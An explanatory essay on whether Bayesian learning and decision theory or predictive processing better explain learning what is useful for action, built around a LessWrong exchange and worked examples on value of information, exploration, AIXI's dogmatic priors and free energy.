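# Can Bayesian learning and decision theory explain learning what is useful for action, or does predictive processing do better?

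## What is the disagreement about?

Predictive processing is a theory from neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. It holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives from the senses and uses the errors in those predictions to correct its model of the world. Bayesian learning is an older and more general account of how to learn. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them by a rule of probability theory as evidence comes in. Bayesian decision theory adds an account of choice, in which the agent uses those probabilities to pick the action with the best average outcome.

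People and animals seem to learn mostly what they can act on. A commuter may know which door of the train opens nearest the stairs but not know what colour the seats are. Some defenders of predictive processing think that their theory explains this and that the standard Bayesian theory does not. Their critics think that the Bayesian theory explains most of it and that predictive processing does not explain the rest.

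Both positions appear in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In *LessWrong Best of 2018* (28 December 2020), a review of a printed collection of the forum's essays on epistemology, the blogger Jacob Falkovich said he hoped to rework the community's ideas about rationality in terms of predictive processing. A commenter who thought predictive processing a poor framework asked what insights it gave, and Falkovich answered with ten points off the top of his head. His second point was that the things a creature can act on most effectively drive the model it builds of any part of the world, and that it learns "what can I do with it" as well as "what is out there".

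Abram Demski, who had written one of the ten essays in the collection, replied at length. His answer to the point about action has four steps:

- Bayesian learning theory "does just fine learning about acting", along with learning about everything else.
- Bayesian decision theory offers an account of how to act on what the agent has learned.
- A standard Bayesian agent does learn about everything, useful or not. That is because the theory assumes enough processing power to update every belief in full.
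- Demski knows of no theory of predictive processing that improves on this. Its methods can help an agent that is short of processing power, but they reduce the error of all beliefs and do not pick out the ones that will be useful for action.

He added that practical Bayesian inference has some tools for focusing on the most useful parts of a problem, and that he had never seen anyone tie them to predictive processing in particular.

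Anyone can check the claims about Bayesian theory on paper. The claim about predictive processing is harder to assess because Demski was reporting that he had not come across something. He hedged it with "to my knowledge", and elsewhere in the thread he called his understanding of the subject shallow. Falkovich did not go through the steps. He said a proper response might need to be as long as *Surfing Uncertainty*, the philosopher Andy Clark's book on predictive processing, and argued instead from the fact that brains evolved inside bodies.

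### Beliefs, choices and limits

The dispute depends on a few pieces of mathematics, which one example can illustrate. A forager finds a bush of unfamiliar berries. Going by similar bushes, she gives a probability of 0.2 to the berries being poisonous and 0.8 to their being wholesome. She touches one to her tongue and it tastes bitter. Suppose that poisonous berries taste bitter eight times in ten, and wholesome ones two times in ten. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E is in:

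P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. For the hypothesis of poison, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The denominator is the overall probability of a bitter taste, which is 0.16 from poisonous berries plus 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) from wholesome ones, or 0.32. Dividing 0.16 by 0.32 gives 0.5, so the forager's probability of poison has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. Her new probabilities are called her posterior.

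What she should do also depends on what she wants. Suppose a meal of wholesome berries is worth 10 to her, poisoning is worth −20, and walking on is worth 0. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Before the taste, eating had an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so eating was the better choice. After the taste, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so she should walk on.

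The values 10, −20 and 0 do not affect the updating. The forager would reach the same posterior even if she had no use for berries. She would also apply the same rule to anything else she noticed. If the veins on a leaf indicate which of two equally nourishing varieties the bush belongs to, an exact Bayesian agent revises that belief as carefully as the one about poison. Demski concedes that the agent learns about everything regardless of use.

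The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities P lies from another set Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over the possibilities x. The result is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. For the forager, the divergence of the posterior (0.5, 0.5) from the starting probabilities (0.2, 0.8) is 0.5 × log₂ 2.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.625, or about 0.32 bits. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.28 bits, so the measure is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also does not reflect what the probabilities are about. If the forager's belief about the variety of the bush had moved from 0.2 to 0.5, the divergence would again be 0.32 bits, even though nothing she might do depends on the variety.

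The measure matters to the dispute in two ways. First, an agent that cannot compute its exact posterior can look for a simpler set of probabilities with a small divergence from it. This is variational Bayesian inference, which Demski has in mind when he says free-energy models reduce the error of all beliefs. Second, he describes active inference, an influential account of action, as a way to bring the probabilities of an agent's actions close to what they would be if the agent were sure to succeed.

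Agents approximate because exact updating comes to require a great deal of computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the bush and its surroundings can combine in more than a billion ways (2³⁰). If any fact may depend on any other, an exact Bayesian agent needs a probability for every combination, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. A bounded agent is one with too little time, memory or computing power for exact updating and planning. Every animal and every computer is bounded in this sense. Such an agent has to leave something out, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to leave out.

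### Three theories with one name

Part of the trouble in the thread is that predictive processing, as Demski complained, "is not one thing". He distinguished between predictive processing as a theory of perception, as a theory of action and as a theory of everything. The philosophical literature has the same difficulty. Metzinger and Wiese's collection *Philosophy and Predictive Processing* (2017) begins with a primer on "Vanilla PP", a label that implies there are other versions.

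According to the theory of perception on LessWrong's reference page *Predictive Processing*, the brain keeps generating predictions from a model of its environment, compares them with actual input and revises the model in light of the errors. Demski basically believes this, and he had few issues with Falkovich's points about perception, such as the idea that predictions run from the abstract down to the detailed while corrections run back up.

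The theory of action extends the idea to behaviour. A brain can reduce its prediction errors by changing its predictions, but it can also move the body so that the predictions come true. The main version of this theory is active inference, which Vance (2017), in *Action Prevents Error*, calls the standard approach to action in predictive processing. The paper's subtitle, "Predictive Processing without Active Inference", suggests that a philosopher could consider accepting predictive processing without it. Demski thinks the extension was worth trying but "doesn't go anywhere". Among other things, he doubts that creatures built to avoid prediction error would find a dark, silent room as dull as people do.

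He also has a more technical reason for keeping perception and action apart. A learner whose prediction turns out wrong knows exactly which prediction to adjust, but a plan can fail because of any of a long series of earlier actions. Working out which action was responsible is called credit assignment, and Demski had argued in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that it more or less requires a model of the world. A theory of action therefore needs the results of perception as an input, which makes it hard to treat the two as a single process. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that a brain which corrects its predictions thereby also knows how to choose. It is weaker against active inference, which has a separate objective for action. According to LessWrong's page, perception minimises variational free energy (a quantity whose minimisation brings an approximate posterior close to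 the exact one), while action minimises expected free energy, a score for plans. The page calls these objectives "closely related", which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same.

The theory of everything is the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It is often presented as a theory of all living things, but LessWrong extends it to all systems that maintain a separation from their environments. Falkovich relied on it in the thread. He argued that an organism that stays at a steady temperature in a disorderly world has to exploit whatever order that world contains, such as the concentration of calories in bananas, and that exploiting order amounts to minimising surprise.

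Demski had heard that Friston's mathematics contains errors, but he did not say from whom, and he later allowed that this particular argument might be sound. His main objection, which does not depend on the mathematics, is that an organism may have to limit surprise to survive, but its brain need not work by minimising surprise. Similarly, everyone in a market economy needs money, but it does not follow that everyone tries to maximise it. The objection does not refute the free-energy principle, but it means the principle alone cannot establish how brains learn.

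Falkovich's claim about maps belongs to the theory of action, and he defended it with arguments from the free-energy principle. Experiments that support the theory of perception do not also support this claim. Even if the visual system predicts its input just as the theory describes, it would still be an open question whether the possibilities for action determine what a brain learns.

### Three meanings of "learning what is useful"

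The phrase "learning what is useful" is ambiguous too, and Falkovich's short statement about action runs several ideas together.

Learning what is useful for action can mean **learning what actions do**. The forager finds out that eating these berries makes her ill, or that boiling them first makes them safe. This is the most natural reading of Falkovich's phrase "what can I do with it". Demski replies directly to this reading when he argues that Bayesian learning covers acting. "If I eat these, I will be ill" is a hypothesis like any other, so evidence can raise or lower its probability.

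It can also mean **choosing which observations to seek**. The forager could taste a berry, turn over a leaf or wait to see whether the birds eat from the bush, and she has to choose before she knows what she will find. Falkovich mentioned a trade-off between acquiring better models and sticking with old ones, and he pointed out that people constantly move their eyes when they look at something. Demski replied that machine learning has better tools for the trade-off. He also said that people look at the most surprising parts of a picture and that babies look longer at objects that surprise them, and he took both as signs of a preference for prediction error. He granted that predictive processing can accommodate this, because a creature might seek surprises now to make fewer errors later. He cited no experiments, so the remarks show where he and Falkovich differ but do little to settle the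 disagreement.

Finally, it can mean **choosing what to represent or compute**. The forager has now seen the leaf and tasted the berry, but she cannot remember every detail or work out every implication. Something has to determine which details she keeps and which she thinks through. Falkovich's statement that action prioritises the map is about this choice. Only a bounded agent faces it, because an agent with unlimited computing power can represent everything without losing anything.

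On this last meaning, Demski and Falkovich were closer than the tone of the thread suggests. Demski agreed that standard Bayesian theory does not specify what an agent should leave out, and he accepted that predictive processing includes one way of rationing effort. Falkovich had written that attention goes to the places most likely to confirm or disconfirm the leading hypothesis. Demski took this to mean concentrating inference wherever predictions and observations conflict most, which he thought made good sense for a brain because harder-working areas use more oxygen. He doubted only that this explains the conscious experience of attention.

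Predictive processing does have priorities, so his complaint must be that they follow error rather than usefulness. The most surprising detail can differ from the most useful one. An oddly shaped leaf may be the most surprising thing about the bush, while the detail that matters for the forager's next meal is a faint bitterness that she half expected. Experiments are needed to find out how much error and usefulness diverge in real brains.

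Falkovich and Demski may therefore have been answering different questions. Demski's reply directly addresses Falkovich's claim if Falkovich meant that minds learn what their actions do. But if he meant that limited minds favour what they can act on, most of the reply is about something else. Only its last step, which Demski hedged, bears on whether predictive processing explains this preference.

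They also disagreed about what predictive processing was a theory of. Falkovich objected that Demski was treating it as a possible model for AI, whereas he meant it as a model of animal brains, which evolved inside bodies. His essay *Confirmation Bias in Action* (2021) similarly treats confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as a feature of human thinking in particular, in brains whose job is to manage and move a body. Demski asked whether predictive processing was supposed only to describe human irrationality or also to serve as an ideal of rationality.

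What would count as success for either side depends on whether they disagree about how brains work or about how brains should work. Bayesian decision theory is usually a standard for good choices, and it can be correct even if no brain follows it. Predictive processing, in Falkovich's version, is a claim about how brains work, and it could be accurate even if brains have their priorities wrong. Evidence about whether a forager's brain keeps the taste of the berry and discards the leaf veins does not automatically show whether that is the best use of a limited brain.

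## How does a Bayesian agent learn about acting, and when is information worth having?

When the forager wonders what she can do with a berry, she wants to know what would happen if she ate it raw, boiled it first or left it on the bush. For a Bayesian, that knowledge consists of the probability P(o | a) that each outcome o would follow if she took each act a open to her. The expected utility of an act is Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where U(o) is the utility of outcome o.

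In the most familiar version of Bayesian decision theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, the agent has probabilities only for states of the world, and an act is a function that assigns exactly one consequence to each state. To describe boiling in Savage's terms, the forager needs a list of states so detailed that each one determines what boiling would do. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, noticed that probabilities of consequences given acts are implicit in this scheme. He also found it restrictive, because in many simple decisions it is difficult or impossible to identify suitable states. He preferred Peter Fishburn's version, in which the agent holds probabilities of consequences for each act directly, and showed that any model of Savage's kind can be converted into one of Fishburn's.

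The forager learns these probabilities in the same way as she learns anything else. Suppose she knows that a bush is poisonous and gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that boiling destroys the poison. If it does, she expects to stay well nine times in ten after eating boiled berries. If it does not, she expects to stay well one time in ten. She boils a few, eats them and stays well. Bayes' rule applies as before, except that the probability of the evidence now depends on what she did:

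P(H | a, o) = P(o | H, a) × P(H) / P(o | a)

The numerator is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the denominator is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, so her probability that boiling works rises to 0.9. Her probability of staying well after the next boiled meal rises from 0.5 to 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) applies the same rule to a whole history of acts and situations. The posterior probability of any hypothesis about how the world responds is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the history if that hypothesis is true.

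Demski's first claim, that Bayesian learning covers acting, is therefore correct as far as updating goes. But in practice, the forager sees the colour of the berries whatever she does, while she usually has to boil some to find out what boiling does. Sometimes a hypothesis lets her learn about boiling from something she has already seen, such as the effect of heat on a related root. When an agent's acts determine its evidence, it has a reason to plan what it will learn.

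### Planning with beliefs that will change

A Bayesian agent plans its learning by treating its own probabilities as part of the situation it is in. These probabilities are its belief state. An act has an immediate payoff, and it also leads to an observation that moves the agent to a new belief state. A good plan takes both into account. Let b be the belief state and V_n(b) the highest total payoff the agent can expect with n rounds to go. Then:

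V_n(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) × V_{n−1}(b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the expected payoff of act a in this round, the sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the posterior after taking a and observing o. With no rounds left, the value is zero. This is a Bellman equation. Such equations usually describe an agent that knows how the world works and only has to choose its actions. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the same method works when the agent lacks this knowledge, provided that its state includes its beliefs. If its physical position matters too, the state is the pair of position and beliefs. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) describes how the agent can then solve the problem by backward induction, working out the last round for every possible belief state and moving back one round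 at a time.

In a simple example of the equation, an agent chooses between two options in each of two rounds. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, and the agent does not know this option's success rate. The agent's prior is uniform, so it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

With a uniform prior, the probability of success on the first try is 0.5. After s successes in n tries, it becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. One success therefore raises the probability to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3.

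In the last round the agent simply takes the better option. After a success that is the unknown option, worth 2/3. After a failure it is the safe option, worth 0.5. If the agent tries the unknown option in the first round, it can expect:

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.083

If the agent takes the safe option first, it learns nothing. It gets 0.5 and enters the last round with two options that each have an expected payoff of 0.5, so its expected total is 1.0. Trying the unknown option first has the same expected immediate payoff but raises the expected total by 0.083, with no bonus for curiosity in the calculation. The gain comes entirely from the second round, when the agent can choose the unknown option again if it succeeded and the safe one if it failed.

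The agent would even give up some immediate expected payoff to learn about the unknown option. With two rounds, trying that option first remains the better plan until the safe payoff reaches 5/9, or about 0.556. The plan's lead over always taking the safe option also grows with the number of rounds. If the safe payoff is 0.5, the lead is 0.083 with two rounds. With three, trying the unknown option first is worth 1.667 and always taking the safe option is worth 1.5, so the lead is 0.167.

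An agent that knew the success rate from the start would do better still. It would choose the unknown option in both rounds if the rate was above 0.5 and the safe option otherwise, earning 1.25 on average. The Bayesian learner earns about 0.167 less. This difference is its regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that follows the best policy from the start. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the best policy for a learner generally has a lower value than the best policy for an agent that knows the truth. The learner cannot avoid this loss on average, because it has to use some of its rounds to learn.

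Suppose the safe option also lights a lamp red or green, in proportions that are unknown to the agent and unrelated to the payoffs. Each flash changes the agent's posterior for the lamp. But no term in the Bellman equation depends on its beliefs about the lamp, so the agent has no reason to choose the safe option just to learn about the lamp. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that optimal exploration does not reduce uncertainty about "distracting or irrelevant parts of the state space".

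This matters for the disagreement between Falkovich and Demski. Demski concedes that a standard Bayesian agent learns about everything, which holds for the evidence that reaches the agent but not for the evidence it seeks. An agent that plans over belief states gives up payoff only for observations that could improve its later acts. Falkovich's claim that action drives the map therefore has a counterpart in the standard theory, in how the agent decides where to look.

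### Bits and payoffs

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected utility of deciding after an observation minus the expected utility of deciding now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked it out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for statisticians, who had to decide how large a sample to pay for. Ronald Howard approached it in *Information Value Theory* (1966) by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee.

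Suppose an agent can choose between a safe act that pays 5 and a risky act that pays 10 if a proposition A is true and 0 if it is false. The agent gives A a probability of 0.6. The risky act has an expected payoff of 6, so without further information the agent takes it.

If the agent could learn for certain whether A is true before choosing, it would collect 10 with probability 0.6 and take the safe 5 with probability 0.4, for an average of 8. That is 2 more than the 6 it can expect without the information, so the agent should not give up more than 2 for any evidence about A.

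Now suppose the agent can only get a test that is right 80% of the time, whether A is true or false. The test comes out positive with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. A positive result raises the probability of A to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.857, which makes the risky act worth 8.57. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.273, which makes the risky act worth 2.73, so the agent switches to the safe act, which is worth 5. The expected payoff with the test is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 5 = 7, so the test is worth 1.

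Information gain, a different measure, is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, or how far the agent expects the observation to move its probabilities. For the 80% test, a positive result moves the beliefs by about 0.23 bits and a negative one by about 0.32 bits, for an expected gain of 0.27 bits. Watching twenty tosses of a fair coin that has nothing to do with A yields 20 bits, one for each toss, but is worth nothing because the agent will take the risky act whatever the results.

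| Observation | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| The truth about A | 0.97 | 2 |
| A test of A, right 80% of the time | 0.27 | 1 |
| A test of A, right 60% of the time | 0.03 | 0 |
| Twenty irrelevant coin tosses | 20 | 0 |

The 60% test shows that evidence about the right question can still have no value for a decision. Even a negative result only lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.5, where the two acts are equally good, so no result gives the agent a reason to change its choice.

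A test's value also depends on the alternative acts. If the safe act is worth 1 instead of 5, the 80% test has no value, because the risky act is still worth 2.73 after a negative result and the agent would choose it either way. The information gain remains 0.27 bits, since neither the probabilities nor the test has changed.

Howard's example was a firm bidding for a contract, and a problem of that kind shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the cost of the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the lower bidder wins. Without further information, the best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 0.281. Learning the cost before bidding would raise the expected profit by about 0.0104. Learning the rival's bid would raise it by 0.281, 27 times as much. Yet learning the rival's bid provides only one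 more bit of information than learning the cost to the same precision.

An agent that pursued information gain alone would prefer the coin tosses to the test. Active inference instead scores plans by expected free energy, which combines information gain with a preference for some observations over others.

### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

In every example so far, the value of information has been zero or more. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is always so when evidence is free. His paper, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, explained why a Bayesian agent should collect more evidence. The reason isn't obvious, because Bayesian theory describes how to respond to evidence the agent already has.

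Suppose that an experiment has possible results e and the agent chooses among acts a in a world whose possible states are s. If it decides now, its expected utility is:

max over a of Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

The agent's present probability for a state is the average of its possible posteriors for that state, with the probabilities of the results as weights. The same quantity is therefore:

max over a of Σₑ P(e) × [ Σₛ P(s | e) × U(a, s) ]

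This describes an agent that has to pick one act and keep it whatever the experiment shows. If it looks first, it can pick a different act for each result:

Σₑ P(e) × max over a of [ Σₛ P(s | e) × U(a, s) ]

The informed agent could always pick the same act for every result, and then it would do exactly as well as before. It varies its act with the result only when it expects to do better that way. The last expression is therefore never smaller than the first, and it is larger whenever no single act is best for every possible result.

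Good was not the first to reach this result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to a neglected paper of 1931 in which Hosiasson anticipated the argument. Frank Ramsey also proved it, in a note published sixty years after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). He showed that the best payoff an agent can expect, graphed against its probability p for some proposition, curves upwards. Evidence raises or lowers the agent's probability, but the average of the possible new probabilities is still p. Because the graph curves upwards, the average payoff at the new probabilities is greater than the payoff at p.

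For example, with the risky and safe acts, the best expected payoff is 5 when p is below 0.5 and 10p above that. At p = 0.6, it is 6 without the 80% test. With the test, it is either 8.57 or 5, depending on the result, and averages 7.

Ramsey concluded that free knowledge brings a gain unless it is irrelevant to the proposition. His agent can adjust its acts continuously, so any change in its probabilities calls for a small change in what it does. The 60% test can be relevant and still worth nothing because the agent using it has only two acts. Its graph is made of straight pieces, and evidence that moves it along one piece doesn't change which act is best. The more finely an agent can adjust what it does, the more kinds of knowledge are useful to it.

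The theorem is about expectations, so free evidence can still mislead the agent in a particular case. With the 80% test, there is a 0.12 probability that A is true and the result is negative, in which case the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10. There is a 0.32 probability that A is false and the result is negative, in which case the agent gets 5 instead of nothing. The value of the test is the expected gain of 1.6 minus the expected loss of 0.6, which is 1.

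Several assumptions stand behind the proof. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" before he examines what it presupposes.

- The evidence has to be free in every sense. Time, effort and unpleasantness are costs, and so is the lost pleasure of a novel whose ending the reader has looked up.
- Looking must not change the facts on which success depends. A card player who glimpses an opponent's hand may end up worse off if the opponent notices and plays differently.
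- The agent has to expect that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Suppose the test is right 55% of the time and the agent knows that it will panic at a negative result and play safe. It can expect 5.75 with the test and 6 without it, so it should refuse the test.

Good assumes that the agent becomes certain of what it has observed, but real observations are often less definite, like a glimpse of a berry at dusk that makes it seem more red than purple. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for such cases that lets the agent shift its probabilities for the possible observations without raising any of them to 1. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that the expected value of free information is never negative under this rule either.

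When gathering evidence takes resources or carries risks, the agent can return to planning over belief states. Tasting a berry becomes one more possible act, which may have a negative immediate payoff and affects the taster as well as her beliefs. She can use the plan to decide whether the taste is worthwhile. But the plan leaves out the computation needed to work it out, which only an agent with unlimited computing power can ignore.

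### Priors that stop exploration

Even with unlimited computing power, a Bayesian agent depends on its prior. If it gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, no evidence can change that, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and zero times anything is zero. The usual remedy is to give a nonzero probability to every hypothesis that might be true. This works well for an agent that only observes, but it may not be enough for one whose actions determine what evidence it gets.

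This time the agent has a more pessimistic prior and chooses for a hundred rounds between the safe option, which gives a reward of 0.5, and the unknown one, which gives 1 or 0. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to the unknown option having a success rate of 0.05 and a probability of 0.01 to a success rate of 0.9. One try has an expected reward of 0.0585, about 0.44 less than the safe option. Even if a single try revealed the true rate, the agent would have only a 0.01 probability of gaining an extra 0.4 in each of the 99 remaining rounds, an expected gain of 0.396. That is less than the expected loss from the try, so the agent never tries the unknown option.

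If the true rate is 0.9, the agent ends up with 50 when it could have expected 90. It gave the true rate some probability, updated correctly and followed the best plan given its beliefs. It will never discover its mistake, because the safe option provides no evidence about the other one. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) qualifies the guarantee for such plans accordingly, stating that the agent acts optimally with respect to its beliefs.

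Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a much more general result of this kind. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and it chooses acts that maximise its expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it has served as a model of what a Bayesian agent could do with unlimited computation.

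Their proof constructs what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π, however poor, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The dogmatic prior gives most of its weight to this environment and a small share, set by a number ε, to the ordinary mixture of environments. While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, so the evidence never shifts weight from one to the other. If rewards run from 0 to 1, any departure has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent will therefore keep to π as long as it expects more than ε (say, 0.01) from doing so.

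The prior still gives positive weight to every computable environment, including the true one, but the agent can get stuck with almost any policy that earns a little reward. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With the wrong prior, AIXI can keep following a policy that gets one digit in three right, when guessing at random would get half right. Their conclusion extends to Bayesian learners generally if the prior can distribute its weight without restriction, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to further classes of environments.

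These universal priors depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. For an agent that only predicts a computable sequence, changing the language changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that nothing similar holds for AIXI, which must also choose actions. AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but in general it does not learn the value of acts it never takes.

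It is unclear how often such priors would occur outside a proof. Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind them unnatural, though they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also found that the problem disappears if the agent can always get from any situation to any other and looks further and further ahead as time goes on. Mistakes are then never final, and there is always enough future left to make a test worthwhile. The forager can't recover from every mistake, because some berries would kill her. The hundred-round example also shows that ordinary pessimism has the same effect as these priors, without any imaginary punishments.

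One response is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized expected utility. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. In the hundred-round example, an agent that drew a new hypothesis each round would have a 63% chance of trying the unknown option at least once. Leike and Hutter discuss another method, BayesExp, which adds periods of exploration and approaches the best possible performance on average over time, whatever the prior.

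These remedies have drawbacks. BayesExp has to take exploratory acts that the agent considers very likely to bring extreme losses or danger. It can also meet its standard of success by entering a trap, because even the best policy earns very little there. Leike and Hutter leave open what the right standard would be. Standard Bayesian theory thus needs no curiosity bonus if the prior is good. If the prior is bad, a bonus may help, but the theory does not give the agent a way to tell which case it is in.

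### Can an agent assign probabilities to its own acts?

The discussion so far has used probabilities of outcomes given acts. Spohn argued that no adequate model of decision should contain probabilities for the acts themselves, even though a Bayesian agent has probabilities for so much else. A person deciding whether to eat the berries needs to know what eating them would lead to and how much she would like it, but she doesn't need a probability that she will eat them.

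Spohn supported this with an argument about bets. The odds at which a person will bet on rain show how probable she thinks rain is. But if someone offers her a bet on whether she will eat the berries, she will decide whether the prize makes eating them worthwhile, so her answer reveals her preferences rather than a degree of belief. Spohn acknowledged that people say things like "I'm unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter," but he took such remarks to be about the chance of being in a situation where shorts would be the best choice.

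His principle implies that an agent without probabilities for its acts cannot have overall probabilities for anything it believes depends on them. Suppose the forager thinks she has a 0.5 probability of being ill tonight if she eats and 0.1 if she doesn't. If she also gives being ill tonight an overall probability of 0.3, then her probability of eating must be (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5.

The philosopher Isaac Levi reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) considers an agent that strictly prefers act *a* to act *b* and can also buy a bet that it will choose *a*. The agent can guarantee a win by choosing *a*, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If betting rates measure probabilities, the agent is then certain that it will choose *a*. But on Levi's view, an agent that is certain it will not choose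 *b* no longer has *b* as an option, so there is nothing left for the principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi called such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation, though he did not claim that they are incoherent.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects all of these arguments. He thinks the betting arguments fail because a bet can affect the very thing it is about. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, because the bet would keep him awake. How he responds to the bet is therefore a poor guide to what he believed before it was offered. In reply to Levi, he points out that rational agents need not be certain that they will choose rationally, and that they may need time to work out which option is best.

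Hájek also describes problems that would arise if agents had no probabilities for their own choices while deliberating. Suppose his wife will worry if and only if he takes a holiday in Iraq. He then could not have a probability for her worrying while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy. His probabilities for his own choice would also vanish when he began to deliberate and reappear when he finished, and neither change would be an update on evidence. Finally, he lists theories that use such probabilities. One is Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, in which an undecided agent computes the expected utility of its options and gradually raises its probability for the better ones until it has decided.

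*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers an intermediate position, that a freely choosing agent's acts are not always predictable, even for someone with full information about the agent and its situation. This weaker thesis allows accurate predictions in many cases.

Hájek is more convincing on whether people can hold probabilities for their own acts, since Levi himself grants that they can do so coherently. Spohn is also right that the standard calculation of expected utility does not use them. But this dispute doesn't affect how an agent learns what actions do. When the forager learns from having boiled some berries, a full statement of Bayes' rule includes the probability that she would boil them under each hypothesis. If she chose on the basis of what she had already observed, that probability is the same under every hypothesis and cancels out. Leike and Hutter set up their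 agents this way. An environment assigns probabilities to observations, with the acts as given inputs, and there are no probabilities for the acts.

The cancellation fails if something hidden influences both the choice and the outcome. For example, the forager might boil berries only on days when she already feels unwell, without noticing the pattern. Her choice is then evidence about her health, and if she ignores that evidence, she will misjudge the effect of boiling.

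One way of planning also requires probabilities for acts. An agent can assume that it has reached its goal and ask which act is most probable given that assumption. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an act a given success is proportional to P(success | a) × P(a), so the act's prior probability can affect which act the agent chooses. Demski described active inference as planning of this kind.

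## How does predictive processing explain action?

Predictive processing explains perception and action with the same components. According to the theory, the brain consists of layers, each of which predicts the activity of the layer below. The lowest layer predicts the signals from the senses. Whatever a layer fails to predict travels back up to it as an error, and the layer adjusts its predictions until the error is small.

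In *Embodied Prediction*, Clark illustrates this with an artificial neural network that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard described in 1999. They trained it only to predict its input, which consisted of patches of natural scenes. Each layer passed only prediction errors up to the next. After training, some units in the lower layer responded strongly to a short line and less strongly as the line got longer, an effect that neuroscientists also observe in real neurons. Lines in natural scenes are usually long, so the upper layer predicted long lines, and a short line produced an error. The strong response resulted from this failed prediction, although it looked like the detection of a feature.

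An error is the signal minus the prediction, so adding the error to the prediction recovers the signal. Clark therefore doesn't think errors replace sensory information in any mysterious way. He compares the process to a game in which one player describes a room that only the other can see. The player who can see the room speaks only to correct a mistake, such as one about the colour of the flowers on the table, and the other takes silence as agreement about everything else.

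Some errors deserve more attention than others. The precision of a signal or a prediction is its estimated reliability, which for normally distributed errors is 1 divided by the variance. Suppose the forager expects a branch to be 60 centimetres away and her eyes put it at 70. Her revised estimate m is the one that minimises the squared errors, weighted by precision:

w₁ × (m − 60)² + w₂ × (70 − m)²

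Here w₁ is the precision of her prediction and w₂ is the precision of the visual signal. In daylight, the signal might be four times as precise as the prediction, which makes the best estimate 68. At dusk, the prediction might be four times as precise as the signal, which makes it 62. Bayes' rule gives the same answers if both errors are normally distributed. Up to this point, predictive processing is a way for a brain to carry out Bayesian updating.

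### Variational free energy

The general version of this calculation uses variational free energy. Let s be the possible states of the world, o the agent's observation and q(s) the probabilities the agent currently gives to the states. Then:

F = Σ q(s) × log₂ [q(s) / P(o, s)] = D(q ‖ P(s | o)) − log₂ P(o)

The divergence D measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the exact posterior. The other term, −log₂ P(o), is the surprise of the observation, which is larger for less probable observations. Since a divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise. According to LessWrong, F sometimes reduces to precision-weighted prediction error, as it does for the branch.

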